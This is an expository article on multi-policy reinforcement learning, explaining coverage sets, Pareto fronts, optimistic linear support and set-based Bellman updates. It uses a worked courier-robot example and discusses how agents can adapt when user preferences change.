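# Learning many policies at once so that an agent can adapt when its utility function changes

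## Vector rewards, utility functions and what it means for preferences to change

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. An ordinary agent trains for one fixed goal and ends up with one policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Multi-policy learning instead produces a set of policies, each of them best for some way of ranking outcomes. When the user's priorities change, an ordinary agent usually has to be retrained, but a multi-policy agent can simply switch to another policy if its set is good enough.

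Most practical tasks involve conflicting aims. The operators of a reservoir, for example, want electricity, water for the fields and no floods. According to *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021), engineers commonly combine the aims into a single reward by assigning a number to each event, such as a positive one for a unit of power and a negative one for a flood. They then train the agent, observe its behaviour and adjust the numbers until that behaviour is acceptable. Hayes and colleagues raise five objections. Engineers choose the numbers partly by guesswork, they end up making trade-offs that belong to a government or a customer, the finished agent's decisions are hard to explain, and some preferences cannot be expressed as a single sum. Finally, people change their minds, and an agent trained on a single reward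 then needs retraining.

The agent can avoid that retraining in two ways. It can learn in advance a policy for each set of priorities that might come up, or it can keep a model of how its environment behaves and make a new plan when the priorities change.

### States, actions and returns

The standard description of such a problem is the Markov decision process. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, define it by six ingredients:

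- a set of states;
- a set of actions;
- a transition function T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- a reward function R(s, a, s′), the immediate reward to expect from that step;
- a probability distribution over starting states;
- a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

The discounted return is the sum of future rewards, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, and the value of a policy is its expected return. The action value, or Q-value, Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows the policy from then on. An agent that knows the Q-values of the best policy doesn't need to look ahead, because it can take the action with the highest Q-value in each state. Q-values also satisfy a recursion called the Bellman equation, in which Q(s, a) equals the expected immediate reward plus γ times the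 expected Q-value of the next state and the action the policy picks there. Most standard algorithms rely on this recursion, which, as Roijers and colleagues point out, depends on the return being a plain sum.

On-policy methods such as SARSA learn the value of the policy the agent is following, including its exploratory moves. Off-policy methods learn the value of one policy from experience gathered while following another. Q-learning, for example, learns the value of the optimal policy, according to the textbook *Artificial Intelligence*. Methods also differ in whether they learn a model of the environment. A model-free agent learns values or a policy directly from experience, while a model-based agent learns to predict which state follows from a state and an action, and uses those predictions to plan.

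### One number per objective

A multi-objective decision process differs from an ordinary one only in its reward, which at each step is a vector with one number per objective. Whatever the agent computes from rewards is then also a vector, including a policy's expected return, which is called its value vector.

When returns are vectors instead of single numbers, there is often no best policy, because one policy may do better on the first objective and worse on the second. Ranking policies then requires a utility function u, which turns a vector of returns V into one score. The simplest is a weighted sum, u(V) = w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + …, with positive weights that add up to 1. Each weight is the amount that one unit of return on that objective adds to the score.

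Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that separating reward from utility can make rewards easier to design. The reward describes the environment, and the utility function describes what the user wants from it. Their example is a landscape with gold nuggets of different sizes at different distances. It is easy to decide that a nugget deserves a reward, but hard to set the reward sizes and discount factor so that the agent chooses as the user wants between a small nugget nearby and a large one far away. With a separate utility function, the user can make that choice after training, provided that the agent has learned a policy for each option. Vamplew and colleagues consider this multi-policy learning the key benefit of the approach. They extend the idea to tasks with only one reward. For example, a mining company may be unable to say how much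 a broken contract would damage its reputation, so the agent can learn one policy for each plausible estimate and leave the choice to the managers.

Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, distinguish three points at which to apply the utility function u. It can act on the average return over many runs, which suits a company that processes large numbers of videos every day and cares about its average power use and delay. It can act on the return of each run before averaging, which suits a patient who will undergo a treatment once and cares about the result of that one treatment. Or it can act on the reward of each step, as in their example of a car that hits things, where the risk of injury rises non-linearly with the force of an impact and many light bumps do not add up to one violent crash. If u is a weighted sum, all three give the same best policy, because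 the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. For other utility functions, the best policies can differ.

### A courier robot

For example, a courier robot might have two objectives, delivering parcels and saving battery. It can choose among only five policies, each with a known value vector for a whole shift. With weight w on parcels and 1 − w on battery, a policy's score is w × parcels + (1 − w) × battery.

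| Policy | Parcels delivered | Battery saved | Score at w = 0.8 | Score at w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| B | 7 | 6 | 6.8 | 6.5 |
| C | 4 | 7 | 4.6 | 5.5 |
| D | 0 | 10 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

At w = 0.8 the robot should follow A, which drives at full speed and returns with an empty battery. B comes second, more than a point behind. If electricity becomes more expensive and the operator lowers w to 0.5, A's score drops to 5.0, the same as that of D, which delivers nothing, and B becomes the best policy with 6.5. An agent trained only for w = 0.8 has only learned A, so it keeps driving at full speed and incurs a regret of 1.5 on every shift. Regret is the utility of the best policy minus the utility the agent obtained.

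Such an agent cannot work out the better policy from what it remembers if it has recorded only total scores. Suppose it once tried E at w = 0.8 and recorded a score of 5.0. A policy with the value vector (6, 1) would also have scored 5.0. At w = 0.5, E is still worth 5.0 but the other policy is worth only 3.5, and the agent cannot predict this difference from the old total. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a reply to the thesis that maximising a reward suffices for all intelligence, concludes that an agent which has observed only its current reward signal has "no basis for adapting its behaviour" after a significant change in that signal. This seems right for an agent that stores only scalar values, but it is too strong for one that has also learned how its environment works.

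With stored vectors, the robot can adapt to the change by computing five small sums and comparing them. This is why the distinction between single-policy and multi-policy methods matters. A single-policy method looks for the best policy for one known utility function. A multi-policy method looks for a coverage set, which contains a best policy for every utility function under consideration. Hayes and colleagues recommend single-policy methods when the user's utility function is fully known and unlikely to change. This is sensible because learning a set takes more work than learning one policy, and the extra work doesn't benefit a user whose preferences never change.

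Roijers and colleagues give an example in which computing a set of plans is worthwhile. The planners of a public transport system want to keep both travel times and pollution low. Both objectives can be converted into money, because economists can put a price on lost working hours and polluters must buy credits on an open market. But the price of credits changes constantly, and computing a new plan every day may be infeasible for a complex network. The planners can instead compute in advance a set of plans that includes the best one for any price, then choose from it each day using the current price. When planning or learning continues during execution, Roijers and colleagues prefer to call weights that depend on such prices dynamic rather than unknown, because the agent has seen every past price but does not know tomorrow's.

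Preferences can also change more slowly, as they do for governments that buy military equipment. A submarine may take more than ten years to build, and an election can change the priorities behind the order. Hayes and colleagues grant that one could learn a single policy and adapt it after each change of government, but decisions would be poor during the adaptation. Learning a set of policies beforehand avoids this.

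### Three kinds of change

An agent's goal or situation can "change" in at least three senses, and a set of policies learned in advance directly addresses only one of them.

In the courier example, only the utility function changed. The streets, the battery and the robot behaved as before, so the five value vectors were still correct and only the scores needed recomputing. Hayes and colleagues distinguish this from a change in the environment's dynamics, since the decision process is stationary and the preferences, which lie outside it, have changed.

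Suppose instead that a bridge closes, and that A, which depended on it, now delivers 6 parcels per shift rather than 10. The operator's weight is still 0.8. The robot's stored vectors still give 8.0 for A and 6.8 for B, so it follows A, which is now worth only 0.8 × 6 = 4.8. If B never used the bridge, it is still worth 6.8, and the robot loses 2.0 on every shift. Storing a best policy for every possible weight would not prevent this loss, because the value vectors themselves are out of date and the robot needs new experience to correct them. A good detour may also be missing from the five policies because no weights favoured it under the old dynamics.

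The hardest change is a new objective that nobody had listed. Suppose residents complain about noise. The value vectors have two entries, neither of which is noise, so the operator can't make the robot quieter by changing the weights, except by luck. Hayes and colleagues describe a similar case with an agent that controls traffic in part of a city. Its designers treat pollution as one objective until someone sees on a map of the results that levels are relatively high around a school. The designers then have to split pollution into two objectives, one for the whole area and one for sensitive places, which changes the decision process itself.

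*Scalar reward is not enough* describes a similar scheme for maintaining deployed agents. If the outcome shows that the trade-off was wrong, the overseer selects a different policy. If value estimates turn out to be wrong or very uncertain, the agent trains further on the same objectives. If the review reveals a new objective, the designers change the system. Only the first repair lets the agent adapt without relearning.

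New objectives that resemble old ones are a partial exception. Shabadi and Mallik (2026), in *Auction-Based Online Policy Adaptation for Evolving Objectives*, consider a robot that feeds cats in a shelter, where requests for food appear and vanish at arbitrary times and places. Each new request gets its own copy of one trained policy. At regular intervals the copies bid for control of the robot, and the highest bidder chooses the actions until the next auction. A penalty proportional to the bid discourages exaggerated bids. In a simulated cat shelter and two Atari games, the method did substantially better than single policies trained for all objectives together. It works because every objective belongs to one family, in this case "reach that location", and the agent trained for that family beforehand. A courier robot could take on a new address in this way, but not a new kind of objective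 such as limiting noise.

Shabadi and Mallik's auction system adapts to the number of objectives but has no setting for how much the user cares about each, because they measure success by the unweighted sum of the objectives. Hayes and colleagues had already objected in general to treating objectives as competing agents, because an equilibrium among them does not guarantee anything about the user's utility. Shabadi and Mallik prove that, under certain conditions, the policy with the most to gain from control wins the auction. This partly answers the objection for the unweighted sum, but not for a user with other priorities.

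### The argument for a prepared set

The case for multi-policy learning comes down to four premises.

1. The reward components that the agent has been recording still matter after the change, and no others do.
2. A manageable set of policies contains a best one for every utility function that may come up.
3. The agent can learn this set while it serves its present utility function.
4. When preferences change, the agent or its user can find the right member of the set.

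If all four conditions hold, the agent can serve the new preferences without further learning. This tacitly assumes that the dynamics have stayed the same, as the closed bridge shows.

The premise that the old components still matter is the most vulnerable to bad luck, because its truth depends on what the designers thought of at the start. For systems that serve many people, Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) state in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* that the objectives must include every aspect of the problem that any stakeholder considers relevant. Listing as many objectives as possible would help meet this condition, but it would put the second premise at risk. Vamplew and colleagues find that most existing algorithms are efficient only for a small number of objectives, with most work considering two to four, while an agent built on one well-known theory of basic human values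 would need ten.

The early evidence for the second premise came from Natarajan and Tadepalli (2005), in *Dynamic Preferences in Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning*. There are infinitely many weight vectors, but a policy that is best for one is often best for its neighbours too, so a small number of policies may cover them well. Their agent stores a finite number of policies, picks an appropriate one for each new weight vector and improves on it. They tested the idea on network routing and on a version of the Buridan's ass problem, in which a donkey starves between two equal piles of hay. Both tests support the premise for weighted sums, but they provide little evidence about problems that need neural networks. Abels, Roijers and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, regard the earlier method as infeasible for such problems and set out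 to generalise across weight changes and high-dimensional inputs.

Off-policy methods let the robot learn the set of policies during ordinary service. While the courier drives for w = 0.8, each step yields a pair of numbers that it can also use to update its estimates for w = 0.5. *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* cites an algorithm that does this with a conditioned network, a single neural network that receives the weights as an input, and says that learning many policies this way adds "relatively little" to the resources required. That is plausible for computation but less so for experience, because a robot that always drives at full speed sees little of what slow driving would bring.

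Finding the right policy ranges from trivial to very hard. In the transport example, the weights come from a published market price. Elsewhere, the user may be unable to state any weights. Then either the user has to choose a policy from the set by looking at their outcomes, or the agent has to infer the weights. Yang, Sun and Narasimhan (2019), in *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation*, claim that after a learning phase their agent can carry out the optimal policy for any given weights, or infer hidden weights from very few samples. They report experiments in four domains.

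The vectors in the table describe a whole shift from the start. If the operator lowers w at noon, when the robot has already used much of its battery, no policy can still achieve B's (7, 6). The robot then needs the value vectors from its current state onwards, which a learner with vector-valued Q-values has. Switching policies may also have effects that a comparison of value vectors leaves out unless someone has made them part of the problem. For example, Hayes and colleagues warn that a government that changes its equipment plans can face cancellation costs, extra training and a period with unbalanced forces.

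*Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (2026) demonstrates a change of weights in the middle of a run. An agent played a game of falling pieces for 1,000 steps, about a minute. For the first 500 steps, the weights were 0.5 on dropping pieces quickly, 0.5 on combinations and 0 on rotating pieces. All the weight then moved to rotation, and after a small delay the agent began to rotate pieces much more often, without any additional training. The paper attributes the delay to a memory layer in the network. This single run, judged by eye, shows that behaviour moved in the right direction, but not whether the new behaviour was close to the best for the new weights.

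*Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (2025), which proposes an AI manager for mixed teams of people and programs, treats adapting to shifting stakeholder preferences without costly retraining as an open problem. It claims that existing multi-objective methods assume fixed objectives and fail when the weights shift during operation. The paper is right about the objectives but overstates the problem with the weights, since Natarajan and Tadepalli designed a method for exactly that case two decades earlier. *Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation* (2026) makes a narrower and fairer criticism, that in most such methods the preferences come from outside and do not vary with the state of the environment. For example, the courier's agent can follow a new w, but it cannot decide for itself that a low battery calls for one.

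### Planning afresh with a model

The other route skips most of this preparation. The transition function T describes where actions lead and does not depend on preferences. An agent that has learned a dynamics model, its own estimate of T, can therefore keep the model when the reward changes and use it to compute a new policy. The courier would plan with w = 0.5, using what it knows about streets, gradients and battery drain, and would find B without having stored it.

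Planning can also handle some changes that a prepared set of policies cannot. If residents complain about noise and the model predicts which streets the robot will pass through, the operator can add a penalty for residential streets and have the robot plan around them, even though noise was not an objective during training. The model must predict whatever the new reward depends on. If it tracks position and battery but not the time of day, the robot cannot plan around a penalty for noise at night. If a bridge closes, the model becomes wrong, and the agent has to learn again before it can plan usefully.

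In exchange for this flexibility, a planner has to do its computing when the new preferences arrive, which the operators of the transport network could not do every day. An agent with a prepared set of policies has done its computing in advance, when time and machines were available, and only has to compare scores when preferences change.

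## How many policies are enough for every utility function

The courier robot needs only three of its five policies to have a best one for every weight between 0 and 1. How many it can discard depends on which utility functions the operator might use and whether the robot may choose between policies at random.

### Pareto-optimal policies and coverage sets

One policy Pareto-dominates another if its value vector is at least as high on every objective and higher on at least one. B, with (7, 6), dominates E, with (5, 5), so the robot can drop E for any operator who always prefers more parcels and more battery. No policy dominates A, B, C or D, so these four are Pareto-optimal and together form the Pareto front.

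Roijers and colleagues argue against simply assuming that the Pareto front is what the agent should learn. They start from the family of utility functions that the user might have. The undominated set U contains every policy that is best for at least one function in that family:

U = {π : for some u in the family, u(V^π) ≥ u(V^π′) for every policy π′}

A coverage set is any subset of U that contains a best policy for every u in the family. If the family is all weighted sums, the subset is called a convex coverage set. For every weight vector w, it contains a policy π with w·V^π ≥ w·V^π′ for every policy π′. If the family is all utility functions that never fall when a return rises, the agent needs a Pareto coverage set, which contains one policy for each value vector on the Pareto front.

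Policy C belongs to the Pareto coverage set but not to the convex one. Its score, 7 − 3w, is at least B's score of 6 + w only when w is at most 1/4, and at least D's score of 10 − 10w only when w is at least 3/7. No weight satisfies both conditions. On a plot of battery against parcels, C lies below the straight line from B to D. At 4 parcels, the line is at 7.7 units of battery and C is at 7. The convex coverage set is therefore A, B and D.

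Some operators would still want C, and a weighted sum cannot express their preference. Suppose the robot must return with at least 7 units of battery and should deliver as many parcels as possible within that limit. A and B don't meet the battery requirement, and C delivers 4 parcels while D delivers none.

A coverage set can also be smaller than U. A sixth policy with the value vector (8.5, 3), halfway between A and B, would tie with both at w = 2/3 and lose to one of them at every other weight. It would belong to U because it is tied for best at one weight, but the robot would lose nothing by leaving it out.

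### The best score as a function of the weights

Each policy's score is a straight line when plotted against w. The best achievable score, v*(w), is the highest of these lines at each point:

v*(w) = max(10 − 10w, 6 + w, 10w)

D is best up to w = 4/11, B from there to w = 2/3, and A above that. The function is piecewise linear because it follows one policy's line until another rises above it. It is convex because the slopes increase from −10 to 1 to 10.

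The same holds for any number of objectives. For two weight vectors w and w′ and any λ between 0 and 1,

v*(λw + (1 − λ)w′) ≤ λv*(w) + (1 − λ)v*(w′).

This is because any policy's score at intermediate weights is a weighted average of its scores at w and w′, and neither of those can exceed the best score at that end. The best scores at w and w′ therefore cap the best score everywhere between them. For the courier, v*(0) and v*(1) are both 10, so no policy can score more than 10 at w = 0.5.

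### Optimistic linear support

Building a convex coverage set the obvious way, by training for many different weights and collecting the results, can waste a lot of work. Hayes and colleagues drew 30 weight vectors at random and trained separately for each on a simulated dam that has to meet the demand for water without causing floods. Most runs ended near the same outcome, about −1.0 on flooding and −10.7 on water demand.

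Optimistic linear support chooses its weights more carefully. According to *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2024), it always solves next for the weight vector that could most improve the current set of policies. The solver can be any method that takes one weight vector and returns a best policy with its value vector. On the courier example, optimistic linear support calls the solver five times.

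| Solve | Weight w | Best known score before | Cap from convexity | Policy returned | Its score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | none | none | A | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | none | D | 10 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 5 | 10 | B | 6.5 |
| 4 | 4/11 | 6.36 | 7.45 | B or D | 6.36 |
| 5 | 2/3 | 6.67 | 7.67 | A or B | 6.67 |

After the first two solves, the robot has policies A and D, whose lines cross at w = 0.5 with a score of 5. The cap there is 10, so a new policy could add up to 5 points. Solving at that weight finds B, which scores 6.5. B's line crosses D's at w = 4/11 and A's at w = 2/3, so the solver tests those weights next, starting with 4/11, where the gap between the cap and the known score is slightly larger. Neither solve improves on the known score, so the search stops.

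Testing the crossings is enough because v* is convex. Between two neighbouring crossings, the best known score is a straight line. If the solver has confirmed that v* equals this line at both ends, v* cannot rise above it in between. It also cannot fall below the line, because the robot already has a policy that achieves it. The search never finds C, because C is not the best policy at any weight.

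The argument also holds if the solver is only guaranteed to return policies that score within ε of the best for the weights it was given. Then v* is at most ε above the known score at each tested crossing and, by convexity, between crossings, so the finished set has a regret of at most ε for every weight. For example, if the solver wrongly returns A at w = 0.5, with a score of 5 instead of 6.5, the search ends with only A and D, and the largest regret is 1.5, the same as the solver's error. The search may recover from a smaller error. If the solver returns C there, with a score of 5.5, C's line creates new crossings at 3/7 and 7/13, where the solver could still find B.

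*Efficiently Constructing Convex Approximation Sets in Multiobjective Optimization Problems* (2023) proves a similar result for a related algorithm, measuring errors as ratios. If the solver's answers are within a factor of 1.1 of the best, the finished set is within a factor of 1.1 × (1 + ε), where ε is a small tolerance.

Such guarantees are hard to use when the solver is a neural network, because ε is usually unknown. The argument also assumes the robot knows each policy's value vector accurately. Hayes and colleagues warn that learned value vectors can be noisy or systematically wrong, and recommend running each policy in a separate evaluation before anyone chooses between them. *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy Transfer* (2022) joins the method to successor features, a way of recombining stored policies for a new reward.

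### Sets of vectors in the Bellman update

Instead of calling a solver again and again, an algorithm can work on all weights at once. Where ordinary value iteration stores a single Q-value for each state and action, convex hull value iteration stores a set of value vectors. Barrett and Narayanan introduced it in 2008 for agents that already have a model of the environment. To update an action, the algorithm goes through the states that may follow:

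1. For each next state, it pools the vectors of all available actions and deletes those that no weights select.
2. It multiplies the remaining vectors by γ and adds the vector reward for the transition.
3. It combines the sets from the different next states, weighting each by its probability, and prunes the result.

Suppose an action earns (1, 0) and always leads to a state from which the courier's five policies start. The first step keeps only the vectors of A, B and D. Multiplying these by γ = 0.9 and adding (1, 0) gives the action's set: (10, 0), (7.3, 5.4) and (1, 9). To act, the robot needs only the current w. In each state, it takes the action whose set contains the highest-scoring vector under w.

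The update takes more computation when outcomes are random. If an action can lead to either of two states, each with three vectors, there are nine ways to combine them, and with ten possible next states there are 59,049. Most of these combinations are useless because the robot has the same weights wherever it ends up. With two objectives and two next states, the best vector in each set changes at most twice as w goes from 0 to 1, so at most five of the nine combinations are needed.

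Agents that learn from experience have a further problem, since their estimates keep changing and the sets can keep growing. Roijers and colleagues describe two remedies. Hiraoka and colleagues (2009) removed vectors that added little to the set, and Mukai and colleagues (2012) picked a stored vector at random and deleted all others within a certain distance of it. Both methods save memory, but the resulting sets are only approximate.

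Pareto Q-learning, which Van Moffaert and Nowé published in 2014, also stores sets of vectors but deletes only dominated ones, so it would keep C in the example above. Keeping these vectors prepares the agent for non-linear utility functions, but the sets are larger and the agent must track which vector it is following. Suppose the user chooses (7.3, 5.4) at the start. After earning (1, 0), the robot subtracts this reward and divides by 0.9, which gives (7, 6). It then looks in the next state for an action that offers this vector. When the next state is random, the agent needs to know which continuation belongs to which state. According to Hayes and colleagues, such methods have so far worked only with tables of states and actions, apart from an initial attempt to combine Pareto Q-learning with a neural network.

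### Are finitely many policies enough?

Hayes and colleagues state that a finite number of policies can cover the infinitely many utility functions, citing Natarajan and Tadepalli, who studied weighted sums. Deschamps, Chaput and colleagues (2026) reply in *Utility-Based Soft Masking for Continual Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that this claim seems to consider only linear utilities. The best policies for non-linear utilities can lie in regions that no weighted sum selects, so covering these utilities may require the entire Pareto coverage set, which can be infinite.

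For weighted sums, finitely many policies are enough if there are finitely many states and actions. Each weight vector turns the problem into an ordinary Markov decision process, which always has a best policy that is deterministic and stationary, meaning that it picks one fixed action in each state. With S states and A actions there are only A^S such policies, so a finite convex coverage set exists. That set may not be small, since 20 states and 4 actions already allow about a trillion such policies.

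With continuous actions, even weighted sums may require infinitely many policies. Suppose the courier can choose any speed and that its possible value vectors form a quarter circle, from (10, 0) to (0, 10). Every weight then selects a different point. But four policies spaced evenly along the arc lose at most 3.4% of the best score at any weight, and ten lose at most 0.4%.

For non-linear utilities, the Pareto coverage set can be infinite even in a tiny problem. Roijers and colleagues adapt an example from White (1982) with one state and three actions, whose rewards are (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). With γ = 0.9, always taking the third action yields (10, 10). Alternating between the first two yields about (15.8, 14.2), which is better on both objectives. An agent whose policy may depend on the time step can follow any sequence of the first two actions. The two returns always add up to 30, but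 this total can be split in infinitely many ways, and no split dominates another.

Randomisation can make a finite set sufficient again. If the operator who wants at least 7 units of battery cares only about the average over many shifts, the robot can follow B on 75% of shifts, chosen at random, and D on the rest. It averages 5.25 parcels and 7 units of battery, which is better than C. Roijers and colleagues prove that mixtures of policies from a convex coverage set are enough for any utility function that never falls when an average return rises. The mixed policies must be neighbours on the front. An equal mixture of A and D, for example, averages (5, 5), which B dominates.

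The mixture is useless to an operator who needs 7 units after every shift, because B falls short each time the robot uses it. Deschamps and colleagues also judge each run separately, so they cannot rely on mixtures. Randomisation can be unacceptable for other reasons too. Roijers and colleagues give the example of flipping a coin to decide a patient's treatment. The reply by Deschamps and colleagues is therefore right for their setting, but they overlook the finite solution for non-linear utilities that Hayes and colleagues give elsewhere in their guide, provided the agent may randomise.

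When the exact set is infinite, an approximate one may be good enough. If both returns lie between 0 and 10, a grid with cells of side 0.5 has 400 cells, and the Pareto front can pass through at most 39 of them. Storing one policy from each of those cells therefore gives a policy within 0.5 of any Pareto-optimal policy on each objective. This limits the loss if utility changes gradually with the returns, but not if there is a sharp threshold. For example, a policy that saves 6.9 units of battery is worthless to an operator who requires at least 7.

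Mixtures also matter for describing the whole front. Li and colleagues show that when an agent may randomise, the front lies on the surface of a polytope, a solid with flat faces. Each corner is the value vector of a deterministic policy. Optimistic linear support finds only the corners. With two objectives, straight lines between neighbouring corners give the rest of the front, but with three it is not obvious which corners share a face. Li and colleagues prove that the policies at neighbouring corners almost always differ in the action taken in just one state. Their algorithm finds an optimal policy for one weight vector, then repeatedly examines the policies that differ in one state from a corner it has already found. With 5 states and 5 actions, only 20 of the 3,125 deterministic policies differ from a given corner's policy in one state. The algorithm finds the exact front, but the agent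 must know the transition probabilities and rewards.

### More objectives

The number of Pareto-optimal policies tends to rise steeply with the number of objectives, because a policy has more ways to be better than each of the others. The second column below shows how many of 1,000 policies would be Pareto-optimal on average if their values were independent random numbers. The third shows the number of possible weight vectors if every weight is a multiple of 0.1.

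| Objectives | Pareto-optimal among 1,000 random policies | Weight vectors in steps of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 11 |
| 3 | 29 | 66 |
| 4 | 76 | 286 |
| 10 | 765 | 92,378 |

These numbers come from a calculation, not from a real task. There would be more Pareto-optimal policies if the objectives conflicted strongly and fewer if they rose and fell together. Still, the numbers show why an agent with ten objectives can discard almost no policies by checking for dominance, and why training on a regular grid of weights soon becomes impractical. Optimistic linear support avoids the grid, but the number of crossings it has to test can also grow rapidly, in the worst case like n^⌊d/2⌋ for n policies and d objectives.

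Most researchers therefore settle for an approximation. *Pareto Set Learning for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) justifies this on the grounds that the front is extremely large in many complex scenarios. Even an approximation can require a lot of experience. In *Multi-Policy Pareto Front Tracking Based Online and Offline Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Che and colleagues (2025) observe that almost all existing methods of this kind train a large population of policies side by side. Their method first trains one policy for each objective, then moves along the front from each of these policies by small updates, and finally fills the largest gaps. On seven simulated robot tasks, it needed up to 77.72% fewer interactions with the environment than competing methods. They justify the small updates with a theorem that neighbouring solutions differ in only one state and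 action. Because the robots have continuous actions, the experiments support the method better than the theorem does.

### Scoring a set of policies

Researchers often compare sets of policies by their hypervolume. With two objectives, this is the area of all points that at least one policy in the set equals or beats on both objectives, measured from a chosen reference point. From the reference point (0, 0), the courier's convex coverage set has a hypervolume of 42, all from B, because A and D each score zero on one objective. Adding C raises the hypervolume to 46, even though C is useless for every weighted sum. The result also depends on the reference point. With the reference point at (0, 0), removing A doesn't change the hypervolume. At (−1, −1), removing A lowers it by 3, and at (−10, −10) by 30.

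Hayes and colleagues prefer measures based on the user's utility. The expected utility metric assumes a probability distribution over utility functions, finds the best policy in the set for each function, and averages the resulting scores. If every w between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the set of A, B and D earns 7.73 on average. Adding C changes nothing, and removing A lowers the average to 7.23. Removing B lowers it only to 7.5, because A and D do well at extreme weights. But if the operator's w always lies between 0.4 and 0.6, removing B lowers the average by a full point. The metric's usefulness therefore depends on how well the assumed distribution matches the preferences that later come up.

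An average can also hide a large loss at particular weights. Maximal utility loss is the largest regret over all the utility functions considered. For the set of A and D, it is 1.5, at w = 0.5. Computing it exactly requires the best policies, which researchers rarely know, so Hayes and colleagues suggest using the combined results of all the compared methods instead.

Yang, Sun and Narasimhan used a different measure, the coverage ratio, which combines the share of the found policies that belong to the true coverage set with the share of the true set that was found. Hayes and colleagues object that it penalises harmless extra policies. A method that returns A, B, C and D scores 0.86, although its set has no regret for any weights. A method that returns only A and B scores 0.80, although its set has a regret of 4 when only battery matters.

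The choice of measure affected the results in the dam experiment too. Hayes and colleagues also trained a multi-objective method that improved a distribution of policies over 30 rounds. In the seventh round, the expected utility of its policies almost doubled, but their hypervolume rose by only 30%.

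## Learning many policies from one stream of experience

An agent can follow only one policy at a time. To learn the rest of its coverage set while it works, the courier robot has to use each step to improve policies it isn't following. Whether it can depends first on what it records.

### What the stream must record

An ordinary agent stores each step as a transition, which consists of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. An agent that prepares for other utility functions should store the reward as a vector, because a total is as ambiguous for a single step as it is for a whole shift. For example, at w = 0.8, one parcel and four units of battery both earn 0.8.

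A robot that records totals can sometimes recover the components if it also records the weights used at the time. If the same transition gave a total of 0.8 when w was 0.8 and 0.5 when w was 0.5, only the vector (1, 0) fits both totals. With four objectives, the robot would need four such totals for every transition, so this works only if the operator has already changed the weights several times.

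The robot should also record the probability with which it chose each action, so that it can correct for the difference between the policy it followed and the one it is learning. It should describe the state in detail too, because a detail that doesn't affect the current reward may matter when the reward function changes.

### The dispute over scalar reward

Researchers disagree about whether an agent needs vector rewards. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) defends the view that a scalar reward will do. It describes an agent that receives an observation and a single number as its reward at each step.

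1. Scalar rewards can represent a wide variety of goals, including weighted combinations of objectives and attitudes to risk.
2. In a complex environment, maximising even a simple reward takes many abilities. An agent that earns a point for every round pebble might have to understand tides, use tools and persuade people to help.
3. Generalisation is one of these abilities, because an agent in one long stream of experience keeps meeting new situations. An animal that eats fruit finds new trees, gets injured or faces a drought.
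4. Solutions to special cases, such as multi-objective learning, do not usually generalise, whereas a solution to the general problem also solves the special cases.

"Reward is enough" hypothesises that maximising reward is enough to produce intelligence and its associated abilities, but it offers no guarantee about how much experience the learning would take.

In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew and colleagues agree that a scalar reward can give rise to knowledge, learning and imitation. They object to the claim about goals because a weighted sum misses some good trade-offs, such as the courier's policy C, and because no scalar can represent some preferences, such as a strict ranking in which any gain on one objective outweighs every gain on another. The objection is correct for weighted sums but weaker against scalar rewards in general. A designer who knows that the operator needs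 7 units of battery can reward the robot at the end of the shift with one point per parcel if it saved 7 units and nothing otherwise. The strict ranking is also less of a problem in practice, because with only five policies a score of 100 × battery + parcels puts battery strictly first.

Vamplew and colleagues argue instead that the vector problem is the more general one. A scalar is a vector with one entry, so a method for vectors also handles scalars, while the reverse doesn't hold. This is true of the inputs each method accepts. But if the utility function is fixed and known in advance, a designer can usually convert the vector problem into a scalar one, as with the payment at the end of the shift. Keeping the reward as a vector is useful when the utility function is unknown or may change.

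Silver and colleagues use "generalisation" to mean coping with new states while the reward stays the same. Vamplew and colleagues grant that a scalar agent may manage this, but deny that it can generalise to a new task, since it has no basis for adapting when the reward signal changes significantly. A defender of scalar reward could answer that the operator's priorities are part of the environment, and that an agent which has experienced many changes of priorities will learn to respond to them. That may be so, but such an agent must first experience each kind of priority and collect totals under it, whereas an agent with vector rewards can compute the total for any weights from the same step.

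Vamplew and colleagues also consider whether a scalar agent could develop its own components. Evolution selected only for reproduction, yet it produced animals with separate signals for hunger, thirst and pain. They reply that an artificial agent would have to modify its own internal structure to develop separate components, so it is more practical for designers to build them in.

### Relabelling old experience

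A scalar agent can adapt more simply, without any change to its structure. Suppose the robot received only total rewards but kept a log of its location, its battery level and the parcels on board. When the operator announces new weights, the robot can use the parcels delivered and the change in battery level to calculate what each step would have earned under the new rule. Replacing the stored rewards with these new ones is called relabelling. The robot can then run its learning algorithm on the relabelled log and find a better policy without driving any further.

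So the claim that a scalar agent has no basis for adapting is false for this robot, even though the robot has learned no model of its environment. The agent that Silver and colleagues describe also has more than totals to use, because it receives observations, and they say explicitly that an effective agent may use such signals.

Relabelling can even help with an objective the designer did not list, such as noise. The robot can use the recorded locations and times to penalise driving through residential streets at night.

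In other cases, the agent cannot compute a reward from states and actions. Suppose customers rate each delivery at the door, and their ratings depend on things the robot cannot sense. The robot can give ratings more weight later only if it stored them separately from the start. In both cases, adapting to a new reward depends on whether the agent can compute it from what it stored.

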